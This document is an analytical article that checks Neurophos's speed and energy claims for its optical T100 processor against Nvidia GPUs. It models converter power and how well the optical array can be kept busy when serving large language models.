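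The T100 might contain two arrays. TechSpot reports that only one optical core fits on the first-generation die, but if each exposure of the dual-reticle design holds a core, the chip has two. The power figures support this, since twice 675 watts is 1.35 kilowatts, which is within the T100's range. But according to TechRadar, the company says the T100 needs only one core per chip. A second array would also explain only the step from 235 to 470.

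The input rate might be 112 billion vectors a second, which would match the 2025 report of clock speeds above 100 gigahertz. At that rate, one array would give 234.9 petaOPS and two would give 470. A 56-gigahertz clock could still be correct if the chip sends a vector on both the rising and the falling edge of each cycle, as ordinary computer memory does with data.

Alternatively, the array could process several beams at once. Light of two wavelengths, or two polarizations (directions in which the wave vibrates), can carry two different vectors to the same weights. Resonators with a broad response, like the ones Bowen described, would suit several wavelengths. Each additional beam would need its own set of modulators, detectors and converters. A 2,048 by 2,048 array would produce 469.8 petaOPS without any of these additions, but the 2026 accounts all give a size of about 1,000 by 1,000.

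The remaining possibility is a counting rule. Because the metasurface controls both amplitude and phase, each element can hold a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. For complex weights *A* + *iB* and complex inputs *x* + *iy*, the product is

(*A* + *iB*)(*x* + *iy*) = (*Ax* − *By*) + *i*(*Bx* + *Ay*).

That contains four real matrix products, so a company could count every complex MAC as four ordinary ones and turn 117 petaOPS into 470. For a language model, the useful gain is only a factor of two. With real inputs, the array delivers two useful products, *Ax* and *Bx*, in one pass of light. With complex inputs, it delivers all four, but combined in pairs as *Ax* − *By* and *Bx* + *Ay*. A model can use the first pair as part of a larger matrix product, but it has no general use for the second, which applies the same weights again in a different arrangement.

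The explanation matters to a buyer because extra arrays, beams or vectors would add real speed, though each would also need extra hardware. If part of the factor of four comes from how operations are counted, the T100 would run actual models correspondingly slower than claimed. Neurophos could resolve this by publishing the number of arrays, the number of vectors per second and its definition of an operation.

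### What "exaflop-scale" describes

The January release uses "exaflop-scale" in its title but gives no throughput figure. One T100 at 470 petaFLOPS is a little under half an exaFLOPS, and the 235-petaOPS version is under a quarter. Only the eight-OPU server, at two exaFLOPS, exceeds one exaFLOPS. The 2025 TechRadar article describes exaflop-class computing on a single chip as a target on the company's roadmap. The term is therefore accurate for the planned server, but only as an order of magnitude for the first chip.

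"Exascale" already referred to supercomputers that perform 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, whereas the OPU's operations use four bits.

### Nvidia at the same precision

Sparsity can easily distort comparisons with Nvidia's chips. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip multiplications by zero when the weights follow a set pattern, typically two zeros in every group of four. Nvidia's sparse rating includes the skipped operations, which doubles the figure. Most models' weights don't follow this pattern, so the fair comparison is with the dense rating, which counts only the operations the chip performs.

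The hardware vendor Exxact lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, at 2.25 petaFLOPS dense and 4.5 sparse. (The column is labeled single precision, which normally means 32 bits, but the numbers match the 16-bit rating.) Halving the number of bits doubles this chip's speed, so its dense ratings are about 4.5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and 9 at 4 bits. Neurophos uses 9 petaOPS for the B200 in the comparison TechCrunch reported. That is the correct dense figure if the OPU's 235 petaOPS refers to 4-bit numbers, as the server's rating suggests.

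Skila AI lists Rubin at 50 petaFLOPS for inference and 35 for training, both in Nvidia's version of FP4. Nvidia credits the higher number partly to hardware that compresses data during inference, so 35 is the safer figure for plain dense arithmetic. Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, should reach 100 petaFLOPS per GPU, according to computing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on Nvidia's 2025 announcement. If its ratio of dense to inference speed is the same as Rubin's, its dense speed would be about 70 petaFLOPS.

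The table shows how many times faster the OPU would be than each GPU. The first OPU column uses 117 petaOPS, the speed calculated from one array and one vector per cycle.

| Nvidia GPU | FP4 petaFLOPS | OPU at 117 | OPU at 235 | T100 at 470 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 9 | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| Rubin, training figure | 35 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Rubin, inference figure | 50 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Rubin Ultra (2027) | 100 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

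The T100's lead falls from 52 times to about five before the chip is due to go on sale in 2028. Nvidia plans to release a newer generation, Feynman, that same year, along with a new specialized inference chip, the LP40, according to Tom's Hardware. The roadmap coverage gives no FP4 rating for Feynman. If Feynman doubled Rubin Ultra's speed, the T100 would be 2.3 times as fast as Feynman, and an OPU limited to 117 petaOPS would be slower than Feynman.

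Some of Nvidia's gain comes from putting more silicon into each GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* notes that the B200 has two dies. Rubin Ultra has four, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, and delivers 25 petaFLOPS per die. The T100 would deliver 235 for each of its two exposures, about nine times as much. For a customer who cares about how much computing fits on a wafer, this comparison favors Neurophos more than the per-chip one does.

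For a full installation, Bowen envisions a rack of 256 Tulkas chips next to Nvidia's NVL576, TechSpot reports. The Tulkas rack would total 120 exaFLOPS at 470 petaFLOPS per chip, or 64 exaFLOPS at the server's rating of 250 petaFLOPS per chip. Lockwood gives 15 exaFLOPS for the NVL576 as Nvidia first announced it, with 576 dies in 144 GPUs. By these figures, the Tulkas rack would be four to eight times as fast. Readers who look up the NVL576 now will find a different machine, because by March 2026 Nvidia was using the name for a system of several racks, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

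### The 16-bit figure

The comparison reverses at higher precision. The server's 1.6 petaFLOPS in FP16 works out to 0.2 petaFLOPS per OPU, and a single B200, at 2.25 petaFLOPS dense, would be faster than the whole server. The press release gives no 16-bit rating, so the server's FP16 figure relies on XPU.pub's account.

The reported FP16 figure could be a misprint, but changing the unit wouldn't give a believable number. At 1.6 exaFLOPS in FP16, the server would lose only a fifth of its speed in going from four bits to 16, which is implausible for an analog array. An optical array could in principle handle 16-bit whole numbers by splitting each into four 4-bit pieces. Multiplying two such numbers would take 16 passes, which would slow the server to about 125 petaOPS, before any loss from the extra additions. The reported figure is nearly 80 times lower than that. Most likely, the chip's digital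 vector units handle all FP16 work instead of the optical core, and 200 teraFLOPS per OPU is a reasonable speed for those units.

XPU.pub's comparison with Nvidia also needs a correction. It lists the 72-GPU rack at 360 petaFLOPS in FP16, or 5 per GPU, which is a sparse rating, and at 720 in FP4, or 10 per GPU, which is a dense rating. The rack's dense FP16 rating is about 180 petaFLOPS. Nvidia's speed therefore falls by a factor of four from FP4 to FP16, still far less than the OPU's factor of 1,250. An operator would gain from the OPU only on models that work well with four-bit numbers.

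### How one product can be 10, 50 and 100 times faster

The published multiples compare different versions of the OPU with different GPUs, sometimes at different precisions. Each row below gives a calculation that reproduces a published claim. Where the source doesn't name a baseline, the calculation is a reconstruction.

| Claim | Source | Calculation that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times Rubin | TechSpot | 470 ÷ 50 = 9.4, both in four-bit formats |
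| 50 times Blackwell in compute density | daily.dev | 470 ÷ 9 = 52, for chips of similar area |
| "Up to 100x" current leading chips | Silicon Catalyst | 470 in FP4 ÷ 4.5 for a B200 at 8 bits = 104, or 1,000 ÷ 9 = 111 |
| 100 GPUs in one chip | TechRadar, 2025 | 234 ÷ 2 for an H100 at 8 bits = 117 |
| 1,000 GPUs in one chip | Space Capital | 1,000 ÷ 1 for an H100 at 16 bits |

The H100 is from the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. eeNews Europe gave the H100's speed as at most 4,000 TOPS, which is the sparse 8-bit rating, so its dense ratings are about 2 petaOPS at 8 bits and 1 petaOPS at 16 bits. The "100 GPUs" claim of 2025 fairly described the projected chip if it worked at 8 bits, as Neurophos had planned a year earlier. The same 234 petaOPS equals the speed of 26 B200 GPUs in FP4.

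The 50-fold claim compares speed per unit of chip area. It must refer to the whole chip, because counting only the optical core's 25 square millimeters would make the figure more than 3,000 times that of a B200. The figure of about 30 in DevX and the video compares energy efficiency, not speed.

Tom's Hardware's version of the tenfold claim can't be right for one chip. Its article on the optical transistors says the OPU is ten times more powerful than the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with a combined 3,600 petaFLOPS. Reaching ten times that figure would take about 77 T100s.

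The release's hundredfold claim is the hardest to defend. The first calculation in the table compares the OPU at four bits with the B200 at 8 bits, although the B200 runs twice as fast in FP4. The second is fair on precision but requires a one-exaOPS chip, which would be more than twice as fast as the T100. In FP4, the T100's claimed speed is 52 times the B200's and between 9 and 13 times Rubin's.

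## Checking the energy claim

In its January release, Neurophos promises up to 100 times the energy efficiency of current leading chips. Dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy it uses per operation, so the promise is easy to test against the company's own ratings. At the 675 watts and 235 petaOPS that TechCrunch reported, the OPU would use about 2.9 femtojoules (fJ) per operation. A femtojoule is 10^-15 joules, and 1,000 of them make a picojoule (pJ).

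For comparison, XPU.pub's figures for Nvidia's GB200 rack work out to 1.2 kilowatts and 10 petaFLOPS in FP4 per GPU, or 120 fJ per operation.

| Rating | fJ per operation | Advantage over the GB200's GPU |
|---|---|---|
| T100, 470 petaOPS at 1 kW | 2.1 | 56 times |
| OPU, 235 petaOPS at 675 W | 2.9 | 42 times |
| T100, 470 petaOPS at 2 kW | 4.3 | 28 times |
| Server, 2,000 petaFLOPS at 10 kW | 5.0 | 24 times |
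| One array, 117 petaOPS, if it drew 675 W | 5.7 | 21 times |

None of these ratings reaches 100, which would take 1.2 fJ per operation. The GPU uses about 240 fJ per operation at 8 bits, so comparing it at 8 bits with the OPU at four would raise the top figure from 56 to 113. The same mismatch reproduces the hundredfold speed claim. Against Nvidia's newer Rubin, TechSpot reports ten times the performance at similar power, which is a tenfold gain in efficiency. (The server's row is a little harsh, since its 10 kilowatts cover a whole machine and the GPU's 1.2 kilowatts leave out the rest of the rack.)

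### Why a larger array saves energy

The optical core uses little power, according to TechSpot, and most of the chip's energy goes into converting data between electronic and optical form. The size of the array determines how many operations share each conversion.

The two-by-two example in the background section uses two input and two output conversions for eight operations, or one conversion for every two operations. A 1,024 by 1,024 array uses 2,048 conversions for 2.1 million operations, or one for every 1,024 operations. This array does 655 times as many multiplications per pass as a 40 by 40 array, with only 26 times as many converters.

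Bowen and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose an array has *N* inputs and *M* outputs, and processes *L* input vectors before its weights change. It then performs *LNM* MACs, or 2*LNM* operations. Along the way it converts *LN* inputs, sets *NM* weights and converts *LM* outputs. With the doubling for negative numbers, the total energy is

2*LN* × (input energy) + 2*NM* × (weight-setting energy) + 2*LM* × (output energy).

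Dividing by 2*LNM* gives

energy per operation = (input energy) / *M* + (weight-setting energy) / *L* + (output energy) / *N*.

The input energy covers one DAC conversion plus the modulator and light it drives, and the output energy covers one ADC conversion. The input energy is divided by *M* because each input contributes to *M* outputs, the weight energy by *L* because each weight serves *L* vectors, and the output energy by *N* because each output is the sum of *N* products.

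Two of the divisors, *M* and *N*, depend on the model as well as the chip. Each is either a dimension of the array or the matching dimension of the model's matrix, whichever is smaller. A matrix with 128 columns would use an eighth of the OPU's inputs, and the output energy per operation would be eight times as high.

*L* depends on the workload, and a low value can erase the chip's energy advantage. Most of the energy for setting a weight goes into charging the wire that carries the voltage across the array. With the capacitance and voltage that Bowen and colleagues assume, charging a 5.1-millimeter wire takes about 0.41 pJ. That adds 0.4 fJ to each operation if the chip uses its weights for 1,000 vectors, but more than 400 fJ if it uses them for only one, which is over three times what the GPU uses for the whole operation. The charging energy also rises with the square of the voltage, and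 metasurface elements may well need more than the 0.9 volts assumed.

In the 2023 seed announcement from Silicon Catalyst, Bowen said optical processors become "exponentially faster and more energy efficient" per operation as they grow. The formula supports only a saving proportional to the array's width, because doubling the rows and columns halves the input and output terms. The saving applies only to those terms.

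### The 2023 comparison

Bowen and colleagues assume 8-bit values and a 45-nanometer chip process. An ADC conversion takes 0.25 pJ, a DAC conversion 0.01 pJ, and the light for one value another 0.01 pJ. A digital MAC takes 0.23 pJ. They put state-of-the-art silicon-photonic modulators at about 7 pJ per value and assume this will fall to 0.5 pJ.

It compares three processors on one layer of an image-recognition network: a digital array of 256 by 256 multipliers modeled on Google's TPU, a silicon-photonic array of 40 by 40, and a large 4F system with modulator panels of four million pixels. Putting the assumed values into the paper's formulas gives these energies for the arithmetic alone:

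| Processor | fJ per operation |
|---|---|
| Digital array | 115 |
| Silicon photonics, 40 by 40, with 0.5 pJ modulators | 19 |
| Silicon photonics, 40 by 40, with 7 pJ modulators | 182 |
| Optical 4F system | 2.1 |

The paper describes the gaps between the three processors as roughly an order of magnitude each. The first gap exists only because of the assumed improvement in modulators. With 2023 modulators, the small photonic array would use more energy than the digital one. Even with the better modulators, Bowen and colleagues expect silicon photonics' energy advantage to be hard to maintain unless the arrays grow.

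The 4F result is the impressive one, but it is for a machine that performs convolutions, not for the present OPU. In that machine, *M* and *N* aren't the rows and columns of a matrix. *N* is only 128 in the example layer, although each panel is about 2,048 pixels across. Memory uses about 6.7 fJ per operation, more than the optics, so the total is closer to 9 fJ.

The model is probably optimistic about all three. It predicts roughly 5 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) for the TPU-like design, while Google reported 0.3 to 2 for the real chip. The paper also seems to contain an error in the optical case. It gives 0.04 pJ for charging a line across the 4F panel, but its own formula gives 0.41 pJ for a line of 2,048 elements spaced 2.5 microns apart. The error hardly matters in the example layer because the ADCs use most of the energy. It matters more on newer chip processes, where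 converters become more efficient but wires don't.

The general formula does apply to the OPU. With *M* and *N* at 1,024, the ADC term is 0.25 pJ divided by 1,024, or 0.24 fJ. The input term, with the hoped-for modulators, is 0.51 fJ. Setting weights adds 0.42 fJ if each weight serves 1,000 vectors. The total is just under 1.2 fJ, almost exactly what a hundredfold advantage over the GB200's GPU requires. The company's target therefore follows from its chief executive's 2023 assumptions, provided that nothing else on the chip uses power and the converters really use that little energy.

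### Real converters at 56 billion samples a second

At 56 gigahertz, each of the array's 1,024 outputs needs 56 billion samples a second. Analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) use more energy at that speed than the formula in Bowen and colleagues' paper gives. The formula depends on resolution and temperature but has no term for the sampling rate.

*A 24-to-72GS/s 8b Time-Interleaved SAR ADC with 2.0-to-3.3pJ/conversion* (2018) describes an 8-bit converter close to what the OPU would need. It drew 97 milliwatts at 48 billion samples a second and 235 milliwatts at 72 billion, or 2.0 and 3.3 pJ per conversion. At 56 billion it would use about 2.5 pJ, ten times the assumed value, even though it was made with a much newer 14-nanometer process.

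At 2.5 pJ per conversion, the ADC term rises from 0.24 to 2.4 fJ per operation, which is 85 percent of the 2.9 fJ in the company's 675-watt rating. The 2.4 fJ includes the doubling for negative numbers. A balanced readout can avoid that doubling at the output by sending the two interference signals to a pair of detectors and subtracting their currents before the ADC. Each result then needs only one conversion, and the term falls to 1.2 fJ. The ADCs for one array would draw about 143 watts with a balanced readout and 287 watts without one.

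At 0.15 square millimeters each, 1,024 converters would also take up about 154 square millimeters, six times the area of the optical core.

Converters have been improving. *A 90GS/s 8b 667mW 64x Interleaved SAR ADC* (Kull, Toifl and Schmatz, 2014) reported a converter that used 667 milliwatts at 90 billion samples a second, or 7.4 pJ per conversion, on a 32-nanometer process. The 2018 converter ran more slowly, which accounts for part of the difference, but a chip due in 2028 could reasonably use a better converter than either.

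Neurophos could also save energy by digitizing fewer bits. Each bit removed cuts the energy of a conversion to a quarter in Bowen and colleagues' formula, and to half in other models. The 2018 converter is nominally eight-bit, but its measured noise and distortion correspond to about 6.2 effective bits for slow signals and 4.8 for the fastest. A buyer would need to know how many bits remain in the OPU's results before comparing its energy use with that of a digital chip, which can add up four-bit products exactly.

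The energy used to convert between digital and analog signals is a familiar problem in analog computing. In 2025, DARPA, the US defense research agency, launched *ScAN*, a 54-month program that aims to eliminate the converters by connecting analog neural networks directly to analog sensors. A language model in a data center can't avoid conversion this way because its inputs arrive as digital data and its weights are stored in digital memory.

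### The rest of the power budget

The OPU needs DACs and modulators for its inputs, lasers, an amplifier behind each detector, and on-chip memory fast enough for all of them. Most of the component values here come from *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*. Several are for parts that run at 10 gigahertz, so these values are more likely too low than too high for 56 gigahertz.

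A DAC in that study uses 16 fJ for each level it can produce. Four-bit inputs have 16 levels, so each conversion uses 0.26 pJ and the DACs draw 15 watts across the array. Six-bit DACs, which would leave some room to correct for uneven modulators, would draw 59 watts. The modulators add 29 watts at 0.5 pJ per value, or 401 watts at the 7 pJ that Bowen and colleagues gave for existing devices. The 1,024 amplifiers draw 30 milliwatts each, or 31 watts in total.

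Laser power is harder to estimate. Bowen and colleagues' 10 fJ per value comes to only 0.6 watts for the whole array, but it covers just the light needed to overcome photon noise. The light must also overcome noise from the amplifiers, which the case study's formula includes. For a 1,024 by 1,024 array with no optical losses, the formula gives 98 watts at the study's 9 percent laser efficiency, or 25 watts at the 35 percent efficiency of the best indium phosphide lasers the study mentions. Losing half the light would double both figures. The OPU may need less laser power because it could use a strong reference wave to boost the signal at the detector, although the reference wave also takes laser power.

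On-chip memory has to supply 57 trillion inputs a second and store as many results. At half a byte per input and one byte per result, that is 86 terabytes a second. Using Bowen and colleagues' figures, this would take 133 watts with small memory banks (1.55 pJ per byte) and 370 watts with large ones (4.3 pJ per byte).

| Component, for one array at 117 petaOPS | Favorable case, watts | Unfavorable case, watts |
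|---|---|---|
| ADCs, with one or two conversions per result | 143 | 287 |
| Amplifiers, one or two per output | 31 | 61 |
| DACs, 4 or 6 bits | 15 | 59 |
| Input modulators, 0.5 or 7 pJ | 29 | 401 |
| Lasers, 35 or 9 percent efficient | 25 | 98 |
| On-chip memory, small or large banks | 133 | 370 |
| Total | 376 | 1,276 |

The vector units and the high-bandwidth memory draw additional power. If each OPU's vector units deliver the 0.2 petaFLOPS in FP16 implied by the server's rating, and are as efficient as Nvidia's at that precision, they draw about 96 watts at full speed. Peddie gives the memory bandwidth as 20 terabytes a second. At 4 pJ per bit, a typical value for such memory, running it at full bandwidth would take 640 watts.

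Neurophos doesn't break down its published ratings, but 640 watts of memory would leave 35 for the rest of a 675-watt chip. The 675 watts must therefore either exclude the HBM or assume a workload that rarely uses it. The T100's one to two kilowatts seems more likely to cover the whole package, since TechSpot gives it for a chip under load and lists the 768 gigabytes of HBM with it. The server's 10 kilowatts should include everything in the box, but it may be an early estimate. Duke Capital Partners' *VP of Systems*, an undated job advertisement for Neurophos, makes the new hire responsible for the power budgets "that make the design close", meaning that its parts fit within its limits.

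Reaching 235 petaOPS with real hardware, whether through a second array or twice as many vectors, would double the totals in the table. The favorable case would then be 752 watts, or about 850 with the vector units, which exceeds the 675-watt rating. But the memory figures are for a 45-nanometer process. If a modern process cut them by two-thirds, the chip would draw about 670 watts without HBM. For the T100 at 470 petaOPS, four times the table's favorable total, plus the vector units, gives 1.6 kilowatts, which is within its published range. These ratings are demanding because they need nearly every component to match its favorable estimate, but they don't contradict what is known about the parts.

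Even in the unfavorable case, with the vector units and HBM at full power, one array would draw about 2 kilowatts for 117 petaOPS. That is 17 fJ per operation, a sevenfold advantage over the GPU in the GB200. The advantage over Rubin would be much smaller. If Rubin draws one to two kilowatts, as TechSpot's "similar power" implies, it uses 20 to 40 fJ per operation at its 50-petaFLOPS rating. All these figures assume the chips run at peak speed.

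The table has no row for the power needed to hold the weights in place, which is a point in the metasurface's favor. Many photonic chips store each weight by keeping a tiny heater on. A million heaters at 2 milliwatts each, the lower of the values in the case study, would draw 2 kilowatts just to hold the weights. If an electric field tunes the metasurface's elements, as XPU.pub speculates, they should need very little power between changes.

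### What whole-system simulations find

Most of the independent evidence on how array size affects energy use comes from simulation. *SKYLIGHT* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a photonic processor that stores its weights in a phase-change material, which keeps its state without power. The processor was simulated at several sizes running ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network. A core of 9 by 8 elements used about 80 millijoules per image, and one of 144 by 256 used about 27.

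The larger core saves energy, which supports Bowen's main argument, but the saving is modest. It has 512 times as many elements and uses a third of the energy, whereas the input and output terms in Bowen and colleagues' formula would have fallen by factors of 32 and 16. Evidently, either a good part of the energy goes to functions whose energy use per operation doesn't fall as the array grows, or the network's layers don't fill the larger array.

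The full core delivers 342 TOPS at 14.4 watts, or 42 fJ per operation, about 15 times the energy per operation that Neurophos claims for the 675-watt OPU. Zhang and colleagues also replaced parts of their design to see what each one contributed. Using heated interferometers to hold the weights raised power from 14.4 to 249 watts. Adding optical amplifiers to make up for lost light instead raised it from 14.4 to 71 watts.

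They conclude that the core is 1.61 times as efficient as an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, at 84 images per second per watt against 52. That comparison doesn't match the 27 millijoules. A core that processes 1,212 images a second at 14.4 watts uses 12 millijoules per image, so the 27 presumably covers more of the system. The GPU's measured result works out to 19 millijoules per image, so photonics is more efficient than the GPU at 12 millijoules but less efficient at 27.

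*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulation software to compare three types of photonic processor, with converters, memory and lasers included. The two papers share some authors, so they aren't fully independent. With small 8 by 8 cores at 8 bits and 5 gigahertz, one design, a crossbar with fast modulators for both the inputs and the weights, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. Interferometer meshes and micro-ring banks had large overheads, mainly in the electronics around the optical core.

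When Zhu and colleagues varied the designs, larger cores were generally more efficient, as the formula predicts. Higher precision took much more energy, which favors Neurophos's choice of four bits. Raising the clock speed improved efficiency less and less, because the power of the drivers and readout circuits grew at least as fast as the data rate. This matters for the OPU, which gets most of its speed from its clock. The 2018 ADC shows the same effect in hardware, since running it 50 percent faster raised the energy of each conversion by 65 percent. A slower OPU might well use less energy per operation, but it would lose the speed that distinguishes it.

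*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* is less encouraging. It puts the limit at about 15 TOPS/W for micro-ring banks, 10 for interferometer meshes and 0.4 for photonic crossbars. The 675-watt OPU would need to reach 348. Larger arrays can also lose efficiency. In the crossbar the paper models, the light reaching each output falls with the square of the array's width, so the lasers eventually use more energy than the shared converters save. The OPU's single reflection should avoid that loss, and its array would be ten times as wide as the largest ring bank or crossbar in the study. If the ring bank's limit also rose tenfold, it would reach 150 TOPS/W, a little under half of what Neurophos needs.

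Two other papers from 2026 are more favorable to optics. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* finds much higher throughput than in electronic designs but describes the energy efficiency only as "competitive". *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* cites system-level models in which the energy advantage of optical processors grows with the size of the AI model. Under Bowen and colleagues' formula, larger AI models also need less conversion energy per operation, because their larger matrices raise *M* and *N*. This holds only until the matrices reach the size of the array, 1,024 by 1,024. The OPU has to split larger matrices into blocks, so its conversion energy per operation stops falling.

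## Checking whether the array can be kept busy

Splitting a matrix into blocks also costs time. The array holds one block of 1,024 by 1,024 weights at a time, and it does no useful work while the chip swaps in the next. Its peak speed is therefore useful only if many input vectors pass through between changes. If *L* vectors use each block, and each change takes as long as processing *G* vectors would, then

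utilization = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak operations that a real workload uses. When *L* equals *G*, the array works half the time.

### Prefill, decode and batching

During prefill, *L* is the number of tokens in the prompt. A prompt of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of English, gives each block 8,192 vectors. During decode, a single user gives each block only one vector. At 56 gigahertz, the array would process that vector in 18 picoseconds and then need new weights.

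Operators get around this by batching, or serving many users together. One new token from each of 256 users gives a block 256 vectors. Operators can batch prompts too, but larger batches take up more memory and make users wait longer.

### The memory limit

The weights come from the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Peddie gives its target speed as 20 terabytes a second. At four bits per weight, a block is 0.52 megabytes and takes 26 nanoseconds to read. One array could process about 1,470 vectors in that time.

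If the chip reads the next block while the array works on the current one, a prompt of 8,192 tokens keeps the array busy for 146 nanoseconds per block, which is longer than the read takes, so reading adds no delay. A decode batch of 256 keeps it busy for only 4.6 nanoseconds, so the array has to wait for memory and its utilization can't exceed 17 percent.

Engineers usually express this limit as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a workload performs for each byte it reads from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) compares chips using the roofline model, in which a processor runs at its peak speed or at its memory bandwidth multiplied by the arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower. A byte holds two four-bit weights, and each weight takes part in two operations per vector, so the intensity is 4*L*. One array needs 5,900 operations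 per byte to reach its peak of 117 petaOPS. The T100 would need 23,500 operations per byte to reach 470 petaOPS, which means using each weight it reads for about 5,900 vectors.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip designed specifically for prefill, had a similar balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* gives it 20 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 and 2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, or 10,000 operations per byte. The T100's memory would be ten times as fast as the CPX's, but its rated arithmetic is more than 23 times as fast, so the T100 would be harder to keep busy.

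Larger arrays make the problem worse. Bowen told the industry site SemiWiki that a chip package's bandwidth grows roughly with the square root of its area, and he presented analog computing as a way to make power grow at the same slow rate. An array twice as wide holds four times as many weights, but if the package grew in proportion, its bandwidth would only double. Each block would then need twice as many vectors to cover the time spent reading its weights. Enlarging the array to save conversion energy therefore also requires longer prompts or bigger batches.

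### The switching limit

Switching could be a much tighter limit than memory. At the one megahertz switching rate Bowen gave EE Times in 2024, each change of weights would take around a microsecond. The array could process 56,000 vectors in that time. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it would work for 146 nanoseconds and then sit idle for 1,000, so it would run at 13 percent of peak. With a decode batch of 256, it would run at less than half a percent of peak.

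At 13 percent, one array would sustain 15 petaOPS. That is more than the B200's dense FP4 rating of 9 but less than half of Rubin's 35, although the GPUs don't sustain their peak ratings either. If the T100 reached 470 petaOPS by putting four times as many vectors per second through one array, its sustained speed on this prompt would rise only from 15.0 to 16.6 petaOPS, because it would finish each block sooner but still wait the same microsecond.

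Bowen gave only an order of magnitude, and the metasurface may have improved since. The 2026 coverage of the funding round doesn't include a newer speed or mention double-buffering, the usual way to hide this kind of delay. In one form of double-buffering, a memory cell behind each element receives the next weight while the element uses the current one. All the elements can then change at once, but computation can't resume until they settle. Hiding the settling time would take at least a second metasurface, which changes while the first one computes.

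The table shows utilization as a share of one array's peak at three switching speeds. It assumes that the chip reads weights from memory in the background and that, with two arrays, each starts switching again as soon as it finishes a block.

| Switching speed | Prompt of 8,192 tokens, one array | Same prompt, two arrays taking turns | Decode batch of 256, one array | Same batch, two arrays taking turns |
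|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 13% | 26% | 0.46% | 0.91% |
| 10 MHz | 59% | 100% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 100 MHz | 94% | 100% | 17% | 17% |

At a switching speed of one megahertz, adding a second array doubles the speed on a long prompt, but only to about a quarter of peak, because each switch takes nearly seven times as long as the computation that follows. Hiding all of the delay would take eight arrays, and TechSpot reports that only one optical core fits on the first-generation die. But a metasurface that switched ten times as fast would be good enough for long prompts. During decode, switching faster than about 40 megahertz helps little because memory becomes the limit.

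Other researchers have proposed faster optical weights. *Rapid-Reconfigurable and Flexible Optical Neural Network Based on Free-Space Optics* (2024) describes a design whose "smart pixel" light modulators would refresh the weights at hundreds of megahertz. These modulators are a different device from Neurophos's metasurface, so the design is only weak evidence about how fast the metasurface can refresh.

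Loading the weights also takes time, however quickly the elements respond. If the chip writes the array one row at a time, as many displays do, with one DAC per column, it would have to write 39 billion rows a second to keep up with the memory. At a billion rows a second, loading a block would take a microsecond. Neurophos could use more converters, but they would take more area and power. A buyer should therefore ask how long it takes to replace all million weights, because that may take longer than switching one element.

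### One layer of a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model makes the array harder to fill. Its feedforward network consists of many separate networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic but splits the batch among the experts. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an expert receives on average 1/32 of the tokens.

This example uses assumed sizes, chosen to divide evenly into blocks, and doesn't represent a particular product. The model has 60 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. In each layer, the four matrices that prepare the tokens for attention and process its result together fill 144 blocks. Each layer also has 256 experts, and each expert has three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048, which together fill 48 blocks. The whole model has about 780 billion weights, and each token uses about 33 billion of them.

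| Work in one layer | Blocks | Vectors per block | Utilization if only memory limits it | Utilization at 1 MHz, one array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens: attention matrices | 144 | 8,192 | 100% | 13% |
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens: experts | 12,288 | 256 | 17% | 0.46% |
| Prefill: both together | 12,432 | | 22% | 0.62% |
| Decode for 256 users: attention matrices | 144 | 256 | 17% | 0.46% |
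| Decode for 256 users: experts | 12,288 | 8 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Decode: both together | 12,432 | | 0.7% | 0.02% |

For the experts, a prompt of 8,192 tokens keeps the array no busier than a decode batch of 256 did for an ordinary model. At one megahertz, the array would sustain only about 0.7 petaOPS in prefill, which a B200 could match at a tenth of its rated speed. In practice, some experts receive more tokens than others, so the chip would have to load some blocks for only a few vectors.

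A busy service could recover much of this by combining prompts. With 32 prompts of 8,192 tokens, each expert would receive 8,192 vectors, and overall utilization at one megahertz would rise to 17 percent, or 19 petaOPS. The matrix products for the whole model would take about 0.9 seconds. Many users would accept that wait for a first token, but the service would need a steady supply of long prompts. If only memory limited the chip, six such prompts would keep the array almost fully busy.

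Decode looks much worse. Serving 256 users uses nearly every expert, so the chip would have to replace about 746,000 blocks to produce one token for each user. At a microsecond per block, each user would get 1.3 tokens a second. Even with instant switching, reading the weights would take 20 milliseconds per token, the same as on a GPU with equally fast memory.

### Attention, where both matrices change

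The calculation so far leaves out the part of attention that uses no trained weights. For each token, the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query by the keys of all earlier tokens to get scores, turns the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and uses those proportions to average the values. The keys and values stay in memory as the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't recompute them for every new token.

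In attention, both matrices in each product come from the user's text. To compute these products optically, the OPU would have to write new keys and values onto the metasurface for every prompt. In prefill, thousands of queries use each set of keys, so the overhead of writing them is acceptable. But the matrices are too narrow to fill the array. Suppose the example model has 64 attention heads (units that each compute their own scores) and each query has 128 numbers. Then only an eighth of the array's 1,024 columns can contribute to any one score, and only an eighth of its rows produce a useful result in the averaging step.

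For the 8,192-token prompt, attention needs about 14 percent as many operations per layer as the weight matrices do, after the chip skips most of the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. But because so much of the array is idle during attention, it would take 84 microseconds per layer, compared with 77 for the weight matrices at full utilization.

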